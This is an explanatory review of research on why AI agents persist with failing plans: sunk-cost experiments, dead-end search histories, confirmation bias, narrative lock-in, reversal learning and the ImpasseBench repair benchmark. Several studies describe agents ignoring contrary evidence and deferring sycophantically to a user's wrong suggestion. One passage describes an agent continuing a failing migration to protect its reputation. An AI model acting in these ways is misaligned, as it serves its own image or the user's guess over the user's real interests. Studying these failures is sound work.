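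An agent that knows of no other plan can still stop. Suppose there is no safe route, and stopping leaves the old database running, at a value of zero. Continuing is worthwhile at any $p$ above 0.4375, so the agent should go on despite both warnings. An agent may also know of no alternative because it never looked for one. Looking takes effort but may succeed, so an agent can be at fault for not looking even if it knew of no better plan.

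An irreversible step changes the decision both before and after it. Suppose the fifth of the ten remaining steps deletes the original database, and that after the first four the agent will know whether the move will work. Even with both warnings, it should take those four steps and then decide, which is worth 79.9, compared with 60 for switching at once and 42.6 for committing to all ten steps. Deleting the original removes the safe route. If stopping halfway is then as bad as failing, continuing is better at any $p$ above about 0.03. An agent that deleted the original against the evidence made its mistake at that step, and may be right to continue afterwards.

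### Is it always irrational to honour sunk costs?

The standard view in economics is that "sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions", as Arkes and Blumer put it in a widely cited 1985 paper. Doody defines honouring a sunk cost as making a choice that one would not have made without the past spending, all else being equal. For example, someone honours a sunk cost if they go to the opera because they paid $100 for the ticket, but would have stayed at home if they had found it. Several economists and philosophers have argued that honouring sunk costs can be reasonable.

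*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that past spending can be worth taking into account because it carries information, and also because of reputation and limits on money and time. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a missing file is in one of ten folders, all equally likely. The first folder has a 9 percent chance of containing it. After nine empty folders, the chance that the file is in any of the ten has fallen to 47 percent, but only the tenth is left, so the next search is more promising than the first was. Repeating a failed tool call usually becomes less promising, because each failure makes a permanent fault more likely. In both cases, past effort matters because of what it reveals about the remaining work. Two agents with the same information and prospects should make the same choice, even if one has spent more.

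*Mnemonomics* (2011) accepts that people with unlimited memory and reasoning ability should ignore sunk costs, but proposes that people who have forgotten why they began a project can treat their investment as a sign that they had good reasons. An agent could be in the same position if its harness has deleted the early part of its history.

Another defence of honouring sunk costs is that it helps people keep commitments. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who know they have this habit can use it against temptation, for example by buying an expensive gym membership so that they will exercise. David Steele objected, as Doody reports, that this is a reason to have the habit, not a reason for any particular act that follows from it. The habit may still correct for other faults. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* imagines a program that never finishes anything because it always overestimates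 new projects and never honours sunk costs.

Doody's own defence concerns reputation. People who abandon a project reveal that they changed their minds or made a losing bet, and either can make them look like unreliable partners. Doody argues that people have therefore come to care about hiding such misfortunes for its own sake, and that acting on something one cares about is not irrational. *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut, 1989) also uses reputation to explain why a manager might refuse to replace new equipment with something cheaper to run. Neither argument shows that continuing is good for whoever pays for the project. An agent that continued a failing database migration to look competent would be putting its own reputation ahead of the user's interests.

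A deeper challenge is that present choices might change the worth of past ones. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who argues that one may reasonably want other people's sacrifices not to have been in vain. Kauppinen, in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, agrees that later events can change the significance of earlier ones, but still thinks it irrational to honour a cost that is truly sunk. He counts a past investment as sunk only if nothing the person can do now or later will make a noteworthy difference to its value for them. A concert ticket that nobody will buy meets this condition. A scientist who has campaigned for nine years against a company's product could still undo what the campaign achieved by taking a job with that company, so the investment in the campaign is not sunk.

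This reply doesn't change the decision rule, because the value of each option should already include whatever the agent can still affect. If a team has spent months preparing for the database move and would value seeing that work used, finishing is worth more than 100 to them. The agent should count this extra value once, as part of the benefit of success, and should not also add the months already spent.

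## Whether past work holds an agent to its plan

Psychologists have studied how past investment affects people's decisions since the 1970s. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked people to play a financial executive who gives 10 million dollars to one of a company's two divisions and, five years later, has another 20 million to divide between them. Some participants made the first choice themselves and others inherited it, and the chosen division had since done well or badly. People were most inclined to keep funding the division when they had chosen it themselves and it was failing. To test the effect of money alone, Arkes and Blumer sold theatre season tickets at either full price or a discount, assigned at random. People who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, although every ticket gave access to the same plays.

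Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the same tendency. Some researchers have tested this by telling a model about a past investment, and others by giving an agent a history of past work, with differing results.

### Stories about past investments

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran 6,500 trials based on Staw's task with o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. In the first experiment, the model gave a failing division less of the 20 million dollars when it had chosen that division itself (4.65 million) than when a predecessor had (5.18 million), the opposite of what Staw's participants did. It gave a successful division about 14 million, whoever had chosen it.

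The model withdrew slightly more money when it was responsible for the failing choice. But the prompt that made it responsible also included a warning that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgement, which may explain the extra caution. The model may also have recognised a famous experiment and avoided the answer that counts as the mistake.

In a second experiment, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. In 500 trials it never endorsed putting more money into a failing division. However, it endorsed moving money out of a failing division in only 12.6 percent of trials, compared with 85.8 percent for a successful one. A model following the divisions' results would have endorsed withdrawing money more often from a failing division than from a successful one, so o4-mini's refusals to reinvest are weak evidence that it ignores sunk costs.

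The researchers then had two models exchange three rounds of messages about a failing investment. Escalation of commitment occurred in 99.2 percent of runs when the models were peers who decided together, and in 46.2 percent when one decided and the other only advised. Peers might talk each other into a bad decision, but the paper's numbers conflict. For each setup, it reports the same percentage as the average share of money given to one division. The overall average share should then be about 73 percent, but the paper reports 48.7 percent.

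The paper also states that about 68 runs in each group would have escalated if the hierarchy made no difference. The correct number is about 182; 68 is the number expected not to escalate. The analysis may have swapped the two outcomes, so the difference between the groups is more certain than its direction. The experiment did not test a single model under the same conditions, so it cannot establish that two models do worse than one.

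In the last experiment, o4-mini played an executive who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was declining while another grew. The executive's stock options depended on the declining division, and the executive was also going through a divorce and paying for a child's college education. On average, the model gave the declining division 68.95 percent of a $50 million budget.

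This result may not show bias. Suppose each million dollars invested in the declining division earns the company $r_A$ and adds $g$ to the value of the character's options, while each million invested in the growing division earns the company $r_B$. A character who cares equally about the company's earnings and their own should favour the declining division whenever $r_A + g > r_B$. All three amounts are future gains, so none is a sunk cost. The character has a conflict of interest, so a model that plays the part faithfully may serve the character at the company's expense.

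The prompt also asked the model to weigh the decision as a leader facing sunk costs and concerned about reputation, which is close to asking for the behaviour. Barkett and colleagues compare the average with an even split, but they ran no trials that kept the same divisions and removed the personal stakes. Attaching the stock options to the growing division instead would show how much of the effect came from the character's pay.

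These are early results on one older model, but a later study of another model also found no sign of the bias in an ordinary written scenario. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave gpt-oss-120B, an openly released OpenAI model, textbook sunk-cost problems and new ones about invented projects. Past spending did not make the model more likely to continue, whereas it raises the share of people who continue by about 35 percentage points.

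Bose also checked whether the model would imitate a bias when the prompt named the experiment. The model never followed a unanimous wrong majority when the task had no label, but it did so 83.3 percent of the time when the prompt named Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. The sunk-cost effect did not appear even with a label. However, *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs.

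### A history of failed searches

In all these experiments, the past investment is a few sentences in a story. An agent's real past is a long record of calls and results, which Xiao and Yu imitated with invented histories. One of their questions is which organisation the curator of the fictional Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer through the curator's delegation. Another chain of documents leads from the organising committee to a company called Meridian Analytics and never reaches the answer.

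The dead-end history contained ten searches along that second chain. The neutral history was the same length to within 5 percent, but its documents were unrelated to either chain. Both groups then had 12 tool calls of their own, and the invented work did not count toward that limit. The researchers repeated this with 200 questions for each model.

They also ran each question with no history. If $p_0$ is the share of those runs that search the productive line, and $p_N$ and $p_D$ are again the shares after the neutral and dead-end histories, the total effect splits into an effect of length and an effect of the dead end:

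$$p_0 - p_D = (p_0 - p_N) + (p_N - p_D).$$

With no history, every model searched the productive line in every run.

| Model | After neutral history (%) | After dead-end history (%) | Effect of the dead end, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 93.3 | 6.7 (3.3 to 11.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 92.5 | 7.5 (4.0 to 12.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 92.0 | 8.0 (4.4 to 12.6) |
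| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 85.0 | 15.0 (10.3 to 20.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 96.4 | 3.6 (0.9 to 7.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 95.0 | 5.0 (2.1 to 9.0) |
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0 | 23.5 | 63.5 (55.3 to 70.1) |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 82.6 | 17.4 (12.4 to 23.4) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 (−1.9 to 1.9) |

Eight of the nine models switched less often after a dead end. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next fell by far the most, dropping 76.5 points in total, 13 because of length and 63.5 because of the dead end. Much of this drop had already appeared with only two dead-end steps. The other seven lost between 3.6 and 17.4 points, so they still found the productive line in most runs. More capable models did not reliably lose less. Opus 5 lost about twice as much as Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company.

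An agent counted as not switching if it kept searching the dead end, but also if it stopped at once and answered "Meridian Analytics". Xiao and Yu report how often agents switched in this experiment but not how often they answered correctly, so the effect's impact on accuracy is unknown. The invented history ended with a message telling the agent to continue "from where you left off". After ten searches about the organising committee, an obedient agent could take that as an instruction to search for more about the committee. The neutral history contained no such line of enquiry to resume.

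An agent might also treat invented work differently from work it has done. In an exploratory version of the experiment, the agents ran their own searches, and the researchers rigged the first five pages of results to favour the dead end. The results were ordinary from the sixth search onwards, but only 12.5 percent of Qwen3-Next's runs got that far, compared with 99.5 percent of Opus 5's.

Among the runs that got that far, the share that switched ranged from 48.7 percent for Haiku 4.5 to 99.4 percent for MiniMax M2.5. Qwen3-Next switched in 24 of its 25 runs, although the invented history had reduced its switching more than any other model's. Those 25 runs may be unusual, because an agent that keeps searching after five unhelpful pages may already doubt its approach. This version also had no neutral comparison, so its results don't show how much the dead end contributed to the runs that did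 not switch.

### Is "sunk cost" the right name?

Staw's participants escalated most when the failing choice was their own. Xiao and Yu tested for a similar effect in agents by giving them a written summary of the dead-end steps and telling some that the work was their own and others that a previous assistant had done it. They detected no difference in any of the ten models, and for eight they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often when the work was someone else's, the opposite of the human pattern, but that difference could be due to chance.

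The test is limited because it used a short summary, while the main experiment used a full record of tool calls. If the summary barely discouraged switching, there was little effect for ownership to change. An agent might also respond differently to calls that appear in its history as its own turns than to a sentence saying the work was its own.

A cost is sunk no matter who paid it, so the absence of an ownership effect does not by itself rule out a sunk-cost effect. It does count against the idea that agents persist to justify their own decisions. A stronger objection to calling this a sunk-cost effect is that the agents had lost nothing. The ten steps did not reduce their budget, and every agent had the same 12 calls left. Arkes and Blumer varied the price people paid for the same theatre tickets, but this experiment did not vary how much agents had spent on the same past work.

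The dead-end searches may instead have affected what the agents believed. An agent that saw ten searches about the organising committee could infer that whoever made them had a reason to think the committee mattered. Past effort can be reasonable evidence, but here that inference would be a mistake, because the results never linked the committee to the curator.

### Continuing the pattern

A simpler explanation is that the agent imitates its own past actions, regardless of costs or beliefs about the committee. Language models are trained to continue text, so developers can put a few examples in a prompt for the model to imitate. The past actions in an agent's history act much like those examples. After ten searches about a committee, an eleventh is a likely continuation.

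Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found signs of this imitation inside small models. They measured attention, which is how strongly a model draws on each piece of earlier text. When writing each word of a new reply, the models drew disproportionately on words at about the same position in their earlier replies. As the conversation grew longer, attention to those replies increased, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same.

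The researchers then deleted all but the latest turn whenever the history reached twelve turns. Averaged over eight tasks, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 54.4 with the full history to 68.9, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 64.6 to 71.1, though GPT-4o-mini did better with its full history on some tasks. These gains don't prove that imitation was the cause, because deleting the history also removes old mistakes and shortens the text. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that in ordinary conversations, errors in a model's earlier replies can spread to later ones, and that replacing the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often did little harm.

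Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, separated the effect of past failures from the effect of a longer history. They paused agents partway through simulated household tasks and added to the history one to three failed actions that had changed nothing in the house. In other runs, they added neutral turns of equal length at the same point. The failed actions cut the success rate by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points, and the neutral turns cut it by 0.9 to 5.9. In matched comparisons, the failures themselves accounted for 1.9 to 3.8 points of the drop.

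Without these controls, the effect looks much larger. In Qwen3-8B's ordinary runs, the success rate was 40.1 percent when the history contained no errors and 6.7 percent when errors made up at least 40 percent of it. Hard tasks produce both more errors and more failures, which inflates the gap. The experiment measured success, not whether the agents changed plans, so they may have done worse for reasons other than sticking to their plans.

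A study of newer models bears more closely on whether agents change direction. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose successive batches of experiments. The models mentioned exploring in 92 percent of their written reasoning, yet they mostly chose experiments similar to those already in their history. When the researchers removed past results from the history and made them available only through a statistical tool, the models' choices became much more exploratory, but their results did not reliably improve.

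These models changed their estimates more than the new data justified, but their choices stayed close to past experiments. An agent may therefore revise its beliefs about a failing plan without changing the plan. However, the study did not test failing plans, and staying close to past experiments can be sensible when the good options are similar to one another.

Reasoning before acting may reduce the influence of an agent's history, but the evidence is mixed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model's own errors in its history lead to further errors, and that showing it only the most recent turns helps. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect of past errors persists in larger models but disappears when they reason first. Xiao and Yu's result for Qwen3-Next would fit this account, because they tested a version without a separate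 reasoning stage. But in Akke and colleagues' experiments, models followed their history even more closely when they reasoned.

Text that a model has written may also make its next steps more predictable. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had two small models write long lists of random heights. They used each model's internal activity to predict a number it would write about three places later. The predictions improved as the list grew, until they explained nearly 80 percent of the variation for one model and almost all of it for the other. Yan and colleagues interpret this as the models adhering more closely to a plan. The models could also have settled into a repetitive sequence, especially since the researchers set them to always choose the most likely next word or number.

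Simple copying cannot explain everything, because in some experiments it matters whether a model thinks an earlier answer is its own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city and then to answer again, usually after advice from another model. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5 percent when it could not. Seeing the answer no longer had this effect when the researchers told Gemma that it came from a different model. Gemma also usually corrected the mistake when they replaced its first answer to an easy question with an obviously wrong one, so it was not copying blindly.

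This seems to conflict with Xiao and Yu's experiment, which found no ownership effect. However, the models and tasks were different, and so was the information that ownership gave. A model that sees its own answer may take it as a sign of what it knows about the city, even if it can no longer see the reasoning behind it. A record of ten failed searches shows where someone looked, and it contains the same documents whoever ran them.

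## How agents miss or discount evidence against the plan

An agent may also stay with a failing plan because it misses or underweights the evidence against it. That evidence can change the plan only if the agent looks where it might be, opens it, understands it and revises the belief behind the plan. The agent arranging the trip to Vienna could have failed at any of these stages.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines long runs that failed. In 68 of them (72 percent), something in the trajectory contradicted the agent's mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. The agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 of those runs, acknowledged it but continued unchanged in 19, and acted on it in 7. An agent may still have considered evidence it never mentioned, so 41 is an upper estimate of how many overlooked it. The sample also leaves out runs in which an agent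 noticed a mistake and recovered, so it can't show how often agents miss evidence in general.

### Searching for support

*Failing to Falsify* adapts a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. To find the rule, they proposed other sequences, and he told them whether each one fit. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" can try 8-10-12, then 20-22-24, and get a yes every time. Trying 1-2-3 would also get a yes and show that the guess was too narrow, because the rule was any three increasing numbers.

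All eleven models in the 2026 study proposed more tests that fitted their current guess than tests that did not. The ratio of non-fitting to fitting tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Reasoning at length before answering did not remove this tendency. Qwen3-32B solved 41 percent of the puzzles with reasoning switched on and 33 percent with it off, but its ratio was lower with reasoning on, at 0.14 compared with 0.50.

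A test sequence that fits the guess can still get a "no" if the true rule is narrower than the guess, so choosing one is not always a mistake. The hidden rules in this study were mostly broad, so the habit of choosing such tests did harm there. It might do less harm in tasks where first guesses tend to be too broad.

### A wrong suggestion from the user

Xiao and Yu followed counter-evidence from the search to the final answer. One of their questions was who wrote the fictional Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three records from the time named the correct author, and three later records named someone else. In some runs, the user said they believed the wrong candidate was the author but were not sure, and asked the agent to check. The agent had eight tool calls for searching and opening documents.

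Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without a suggestion, then with the wrong suggestion. The last column covers only the runs in which the agent opened counter-evidence.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Search returned counter-evidence (%) | Agent opened it (%) | Wrong author after opening it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0 → 20.5 | 75.5 → 20.5 | 19 → 12 |
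| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5 → 34.5 | 75.5 → 33.0 | 1 → 0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5 → 66.0 | 58.0 → 25.5 | 2 → 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5 → 75.0 | 74.5 → 67.5 | 23 → 45 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 75.5 → 73.7 | 1 → 25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3 → 75.4 | 75.3 → 74.4 | 5 → 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | 75.5 → 75.5 | 73.5 → 75.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None detected | 79.5 → 80.5 | 76.5 → 78.0 | 1 → 1 |
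| Claude Opus 5 | None detected | 77.0 → 79.0 | 76.5 → 77.0 | 0 → 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol mostly failed at the first stage. After the user's wrong suggestion, their searches seldom returned a document that contradicted it. The suggested name appeared in 79 percent of Luna's queries, up from 14 percent, and in 68 percent of Sol's, up from 15 percent. The search tool matched keywords, so a query containing a name tended to return documents about that person. The models may have been looking for support or simply copying the user's words into their queries.

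When the user had suggested an answer, Qwen3-Next usually found the counter-evidence but didn't open it. It opened a contradicting document in 39 percent of the runs where one appeared in its results, compared with 77 percent when the user had suggested nothing. GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and Haiku 4.5 opened these documents about as often with a suggestion as without one, but were more likely to give the wrong answer afterwards, so a better search tool would probably make little difference for them.

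The effect is hard to attribute to confirmation bias because the suggestion came from a user. A user who names a candidate may know something, so it can be reasonable to give the name some weight. Models also tend to agree with users regardless of the evidence, which researchers call sycophancy. Confirmation bias, trust and sycophancy would all make a wrong suggestion harmful and a correct one helpful. Correct suggestions raised accuracy by between 2 and 30.5 points, which is consistent with all three.

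Xiao and Yu also asked agents to state a hypothesis of their own before searching. Accuracy changed by between −6 and +9.5 points, and the only statistically significant change was an improvement, in GLM-5. The agents' hypotheses differed from the user's in content and in how often they were right, so this result doesn't establish that agents were deferring to the user. A fairer comparison would use the same wrong name in every run and attribute it to the user in some runs and to the agent's earlier guess in others.

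### Whatever comes first

An agent can also base its first guess on whatever its search returns first. To test this, Xiao and Yu asked questions such as who directed the fictional Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of results always contained one document naming the right person, one naming the wrong person and one irrelevant document. They changed only whether the document with the right name or the one with the wrong name came first.

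Putting the wrong document first made wrong answers more common in all nine models with a detected effect. The increase ranged from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66 points for MiniMax M2.5. GLM-5 declined to choose either person in 89 percent of runs, so its small increase is not evidence of good judgement. Claude Fable 5 had too many missing responses to establish even the direction of its effect.

Declining to name either person was defensible. Each agent had three tool calls, so after one search it could open only two documents. The full collection contained three documents for the right person and two for the wrong one, but an agent that opened one of each could not know this. Even so, the order of two search results should not decide which person an agent names.

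When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 named the wrong person in 43 percent of the runs where it didn't open the right document and in none of the 58 runs where it did. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in almost every run and still named the wrong person 69 percent of the time. But in the authorship experiment, Sol almost never gave the wrong author after opening counter-evidence. Whether an agent misses evidence or discounts it therefore depends on the task as well as the model, so a developer who has seen Sol fail to search in one setting cannot assume that searching is its weak point everywhere.

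In another version of the experiment, the prompt contained the full text of all five documents about the two people, so agents had nothing to search for. The order effect was undetectable in nine of the ten models. Agents in this version had more evidence and did not have to use calls to read it, and either difference could explain the improvement.

An agent searching the open web has many chances to follow a poor lead. In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's o3 model in four harnesses on 300 BrowseComp questions, whose answers are hard to find online. They counted a run as showing confirmation bias if at least half of its queries focused on one wrong candidate answer. This happened in 6.7 to 9.7 percent of runs, depending on the harness.

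One question described someone who got a job as a coordinator in 2012, had a child born in the United States and released a debut single between 2010 and 2015. The answer was Nick Mutuma, a Kenyan actor. The example searches include many Filipina actresses, although none of these clues mentions the Philippines. The definition would miss an agent that moved from one Filipina actress to another without questioning the nationality. It could also include an agent that spent half its queries thoroughly checking a plausible candidate before rejecting them.

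In this example, a page about Mutuma appeared among the results, but the agent did not use it. This problem was more common in the longer runs. In the researchers' own harness, which allowed up to 150 tool calls, the correct answer appeared in the trajectory but went unused in 30.7 percent of runs. The harness answered 56 percent of questions correctly, so these cases make up about 70 percent of its failures. Some of the pages containing the correct answer may have given the agent little reason to connect it with the question.

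### Evidence against prior knowledge

Models also begin a task with beliefs from their training. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested how much agents rely on these beliefs instead of the data. They gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in cells, along with the data needed to answer them. They then edited the data to support a different option, for example by moving a gene's activity from one type of cell to another, and ran the same agents again.

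Agents using three Claude models followed the edited data in 61 percent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 percent. Poor analysis could have produced this result, so Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. Accuracy on the original data barely changed, so the agents could do the analysis. Accuracy without any data fell from 87 to 27 percent, because the agents could no longer rely on what they knew about the genes. With the coded names, they followed the edited data in 93 percent of runs, up from 58 percent.

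Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, though a scientist might sensibly check for an error when data contradicted well-established biology. Even when the edited data looked biologically ordinary, agents followed the edits only 67 percent of the time. The more accurate Claude agents were not more responsive. Haiku 4.5, the least accurate of the three on the original data, followed the edits in 72 percent of runs, compared with 59 percent for Opus 5.5 and 52 percent for Sonnet 5.

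### Evidence that leaves the belief unchanged

Laboratory work requires an agent to revise its beliefs repeatedly. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) built test environments in eight areas of science. In one, an agent had to identify the metals dissolved in a solution by adding reagents, heating it or testing its flame colour. Each test used up some of the limited supply of solution.

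The researchers labelled each step in a sample of trajectories as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment, and recorded the links between steps. In 68 percent of the trajectories, the agent obtained at least one result and continued without using it. In 71 percent, it never updated a belief, and in only 26 percent, it revised one because of contradictory evidence. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* that an agent that has clear evidence against a line of investigation "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan".

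The percentages support a weaker claim. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no reason to change it, so some of the 71 percent may have been right to keep theirs. A long trajectory is also more likely to contain at least one unused result, and not every result matters. Agents left evidence unused more often in routine procedures (82 percent) than in tasks that depended on testing hypotheses (60 percent), where doing so is more likely to be a mistake. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all from 2024 or 2025.

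The labels also depend on what agents wrote, and an agent can change its mind without writing that down. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that went from hypotheses to tests to evidence and back to new hypotheses or tests, but never stated a belief and updated it against the results. Its next test might reflect what it had learned, but a reader of the trajectory would struggle to trace which result had changed which belief.

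*Let It Go*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a mechanism called narrative lock-in for this kind of failure. An agent produces a fluent, consistent explanation that seems to account for everything, then treats it as established fact when interpreting later evidence and deciding what to do next. Suppose the travel agent decides after the first failed booking that the airline's website is down. Every later error will seem to confirm this, even if the bookings are failing because the flight is full.

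The researchers reproduced narrative lock-in in experiments designed to trigger it, using four models and eight kinds of task. Corrections from the user, separate critic modules and instructions to reflect often failed to end it. The proposed explanation is that each of these may start from the same false premise. For example, if the travel agent asks itself how best to deal with a broken website, it may choose a better way to wait without checking whether the website is broken.

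The failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* fit this account. In 34 of them, the agent responded to some prompt, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but no response fully removed the original error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop returned in a different form. Counting changes of plan would have made these agents look flexible.

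Much newer models also tend to settle early. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, tested six recent models on tasks from the group's own work and found that they relied on their first attempts in research tasks. This need not involve discounting evidence, because a model that never tests its first attempt may have no evidence against it.

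### When the world changes without warning

In most of these experiments, the agent's belief was wrong from the start. Plan continuation bias also affects plans that were right until circumstances changed. Psychologists study this case with reversal learning tasks, in which a participant learns by trial and error which of two options gives more reward, and then the other option becomes the better one without notice.

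In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three models choose between two planets 250 times. One planet gave a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, though at times both gave a reward 50 percent of the time. The prompt warned that the better planet might change several times. All three models stayed with a planet more than 93 percent of the time after a win. After a loss, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash switched in 21 to 24 percent of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2 in about 4 percent, compared with 50 percent for people.

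Switching after a single loss is often a mistake, though. Suppose a player is 90 percent sure that the current planet is the one that wins 80 percent of the time, not the one that wins 20 percent. A loss is four times as likely on the worse planet, so one loss lowers the odds from 9:1 to 2.25:1, or 69 percent, and the player should stay. A second loss lowers the probability to 36 percent, and the player should switch. People may therefore have switched too readily, and the models' reluctance to switch after one loss is weak evidence of bias.

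The number of times players chose the old planet before switching is better evidence. After a reversal, people chose it about 3 times in a row. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash chose it about 7 times when the changes followed a fixed cycle, and 10 or 11 times when they came in random order. Seven visits to a planet that pays out 20 percent of the time would produce five or six losses on average. DeepSeek's figure for the fixed cycle was about 20, but the odds changed again after at most 16 choices, so that average must include choices made after the next change. The models had to answer with a single letter, and might have done better with room to reason in writing.

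*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) studies the problem in a setting closer to an agent's ordinary work. It adapts the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people are told only "right" or "wrong" as they sort cards and must infer the sorting rule, which changes without warning. The agents handled scheduling requests over 90 turns, using three groups of tools that could all do the same job. Only one group was reliable at a time, and the tools' descriptions didn't show which, so agents had to learn this from whether their calls succeeded.

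Group A was reliable for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then split each run into three branches. The reliable group went back to A in one branch, stayed B in another and changed to C, which had never been reliable, in the third. Ye split the two branches with a change again in the same way after turn 65. The branches with no change served as controls.

Ye's main measure starts with $s_k$, the share of an agent's calls that went to the reliable group in the $k$-th period after the first 15 turns. Set-shifting accuracy is the product of these shares:

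$$\Phi = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k.$$

An agent that called the reliable group and one other group on every turn would have a share of one half in each period and an accuracy of one eighth after three periods. It could still complete every request, because Ye counted a turn as complete if the agent called at least one reliable tool, used the necessary supporting tools and took no forbidden action. Another measure, the single-routine rate, is the share of periods in which an agent used the same combination of groups on every turn.

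The first column of figures below covers all periods, and the others cover the 25 turns after the change from B to C.

| Model | Single-routine rate (%) | Calls to the reliable group (%) | Turns with no call to it (%) | Requests completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 66 | 17 | 39 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50 | 40 | 34 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 66 | 23 | 57 | 39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 25 | 13 | 87 |

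DeepSeek tended to commit to one group early in a run and keep it. Nearly all of DeepSeek's calls were correct if that group later became the reliable one, and almost none were otherwise. With only two other groups to try, it should have found a working one within a few turns. The agents received the evidence directly, as failed calls, so looking in the wrong place does not explain their persistence.

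GPT-5.5 rarely settled into a routine. It kept several groups in use and completed 87 percent of requests after the change, although only a quarter of its calls went to the reliable group. This protected it from the change but doesn't show that it noticed the change, because an agent that calls every group will succeed whichever group works. The extra calls take time, and the approach would be dangerous with tools that send messages or buy tickets. Later in the run, when the reliable group went from B back to A and then to C, GPT-5.5 completed only 69 percent of requests, about the same as MiMo.

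*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) counts a similar error, in which agents use commands that worked earlier in a task but no longer do. Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.67 such calls per task and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. When the researchers combined the changing commands with other difficulties, Claude Sonnet 5's count more than doubled, to 5.32, while the counts for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell because those two models ended the task early.

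## Agents that see the plan has failed and do not change course

An agent that keeps calling a broken tool has the failed calls in its history, but it may be unclear how many failures should have been enough for it to change course. Chen and colleagues addressed this in their benchmark ImpasseBench by scoring what agents do after $t^*$, the step at which the results so far show what is wrong.

### Repair tasks with an obstacle

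The benchmark starts with 102 faulty programs from ten Python projects. An agent could repair each one in a working environment. The researchers then introduced one of twelve faults, most of which affect the agent's environment but leave the repair task unchanged. Several involve the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's commands run.

| Obstacle | Faults | What the agent should do |
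|---|---|---|
| Needs outside help | Read-only disk; full disk; unreadable source code; source code locked against changes; missing software package; sandbox lost early | Check for a permitted way to recover, then report what help it needs |
| Prevents testing | Unreadable tests; damaged Python installation; sandbox lost after an edit | Save the repair and report that it is unverified |
| Temporary | One failed call to Git, a version-control tool; two failed calls to the sandbox | Try again and continue |
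| Nothing to repair | The reported bug is already gone | Leave the code alone and report this |

Fixed rules locate $t^*$ by matching the agent's calls and results against a description of the fault that the agent never sees. For faults in the environment that do not clear, let $F_t$ be the longest unbroken series of failures the fault has caused by step $t$, and $k$ the number required. Let $D_t$ be 1 once a result has shown the cause, and $R_t$ be 1 once any required attempt at recovery has failed. Then

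$$t^* = \min\{t : F_t \ge k,\ D_t = 1,\ R_t = 1\}.$$

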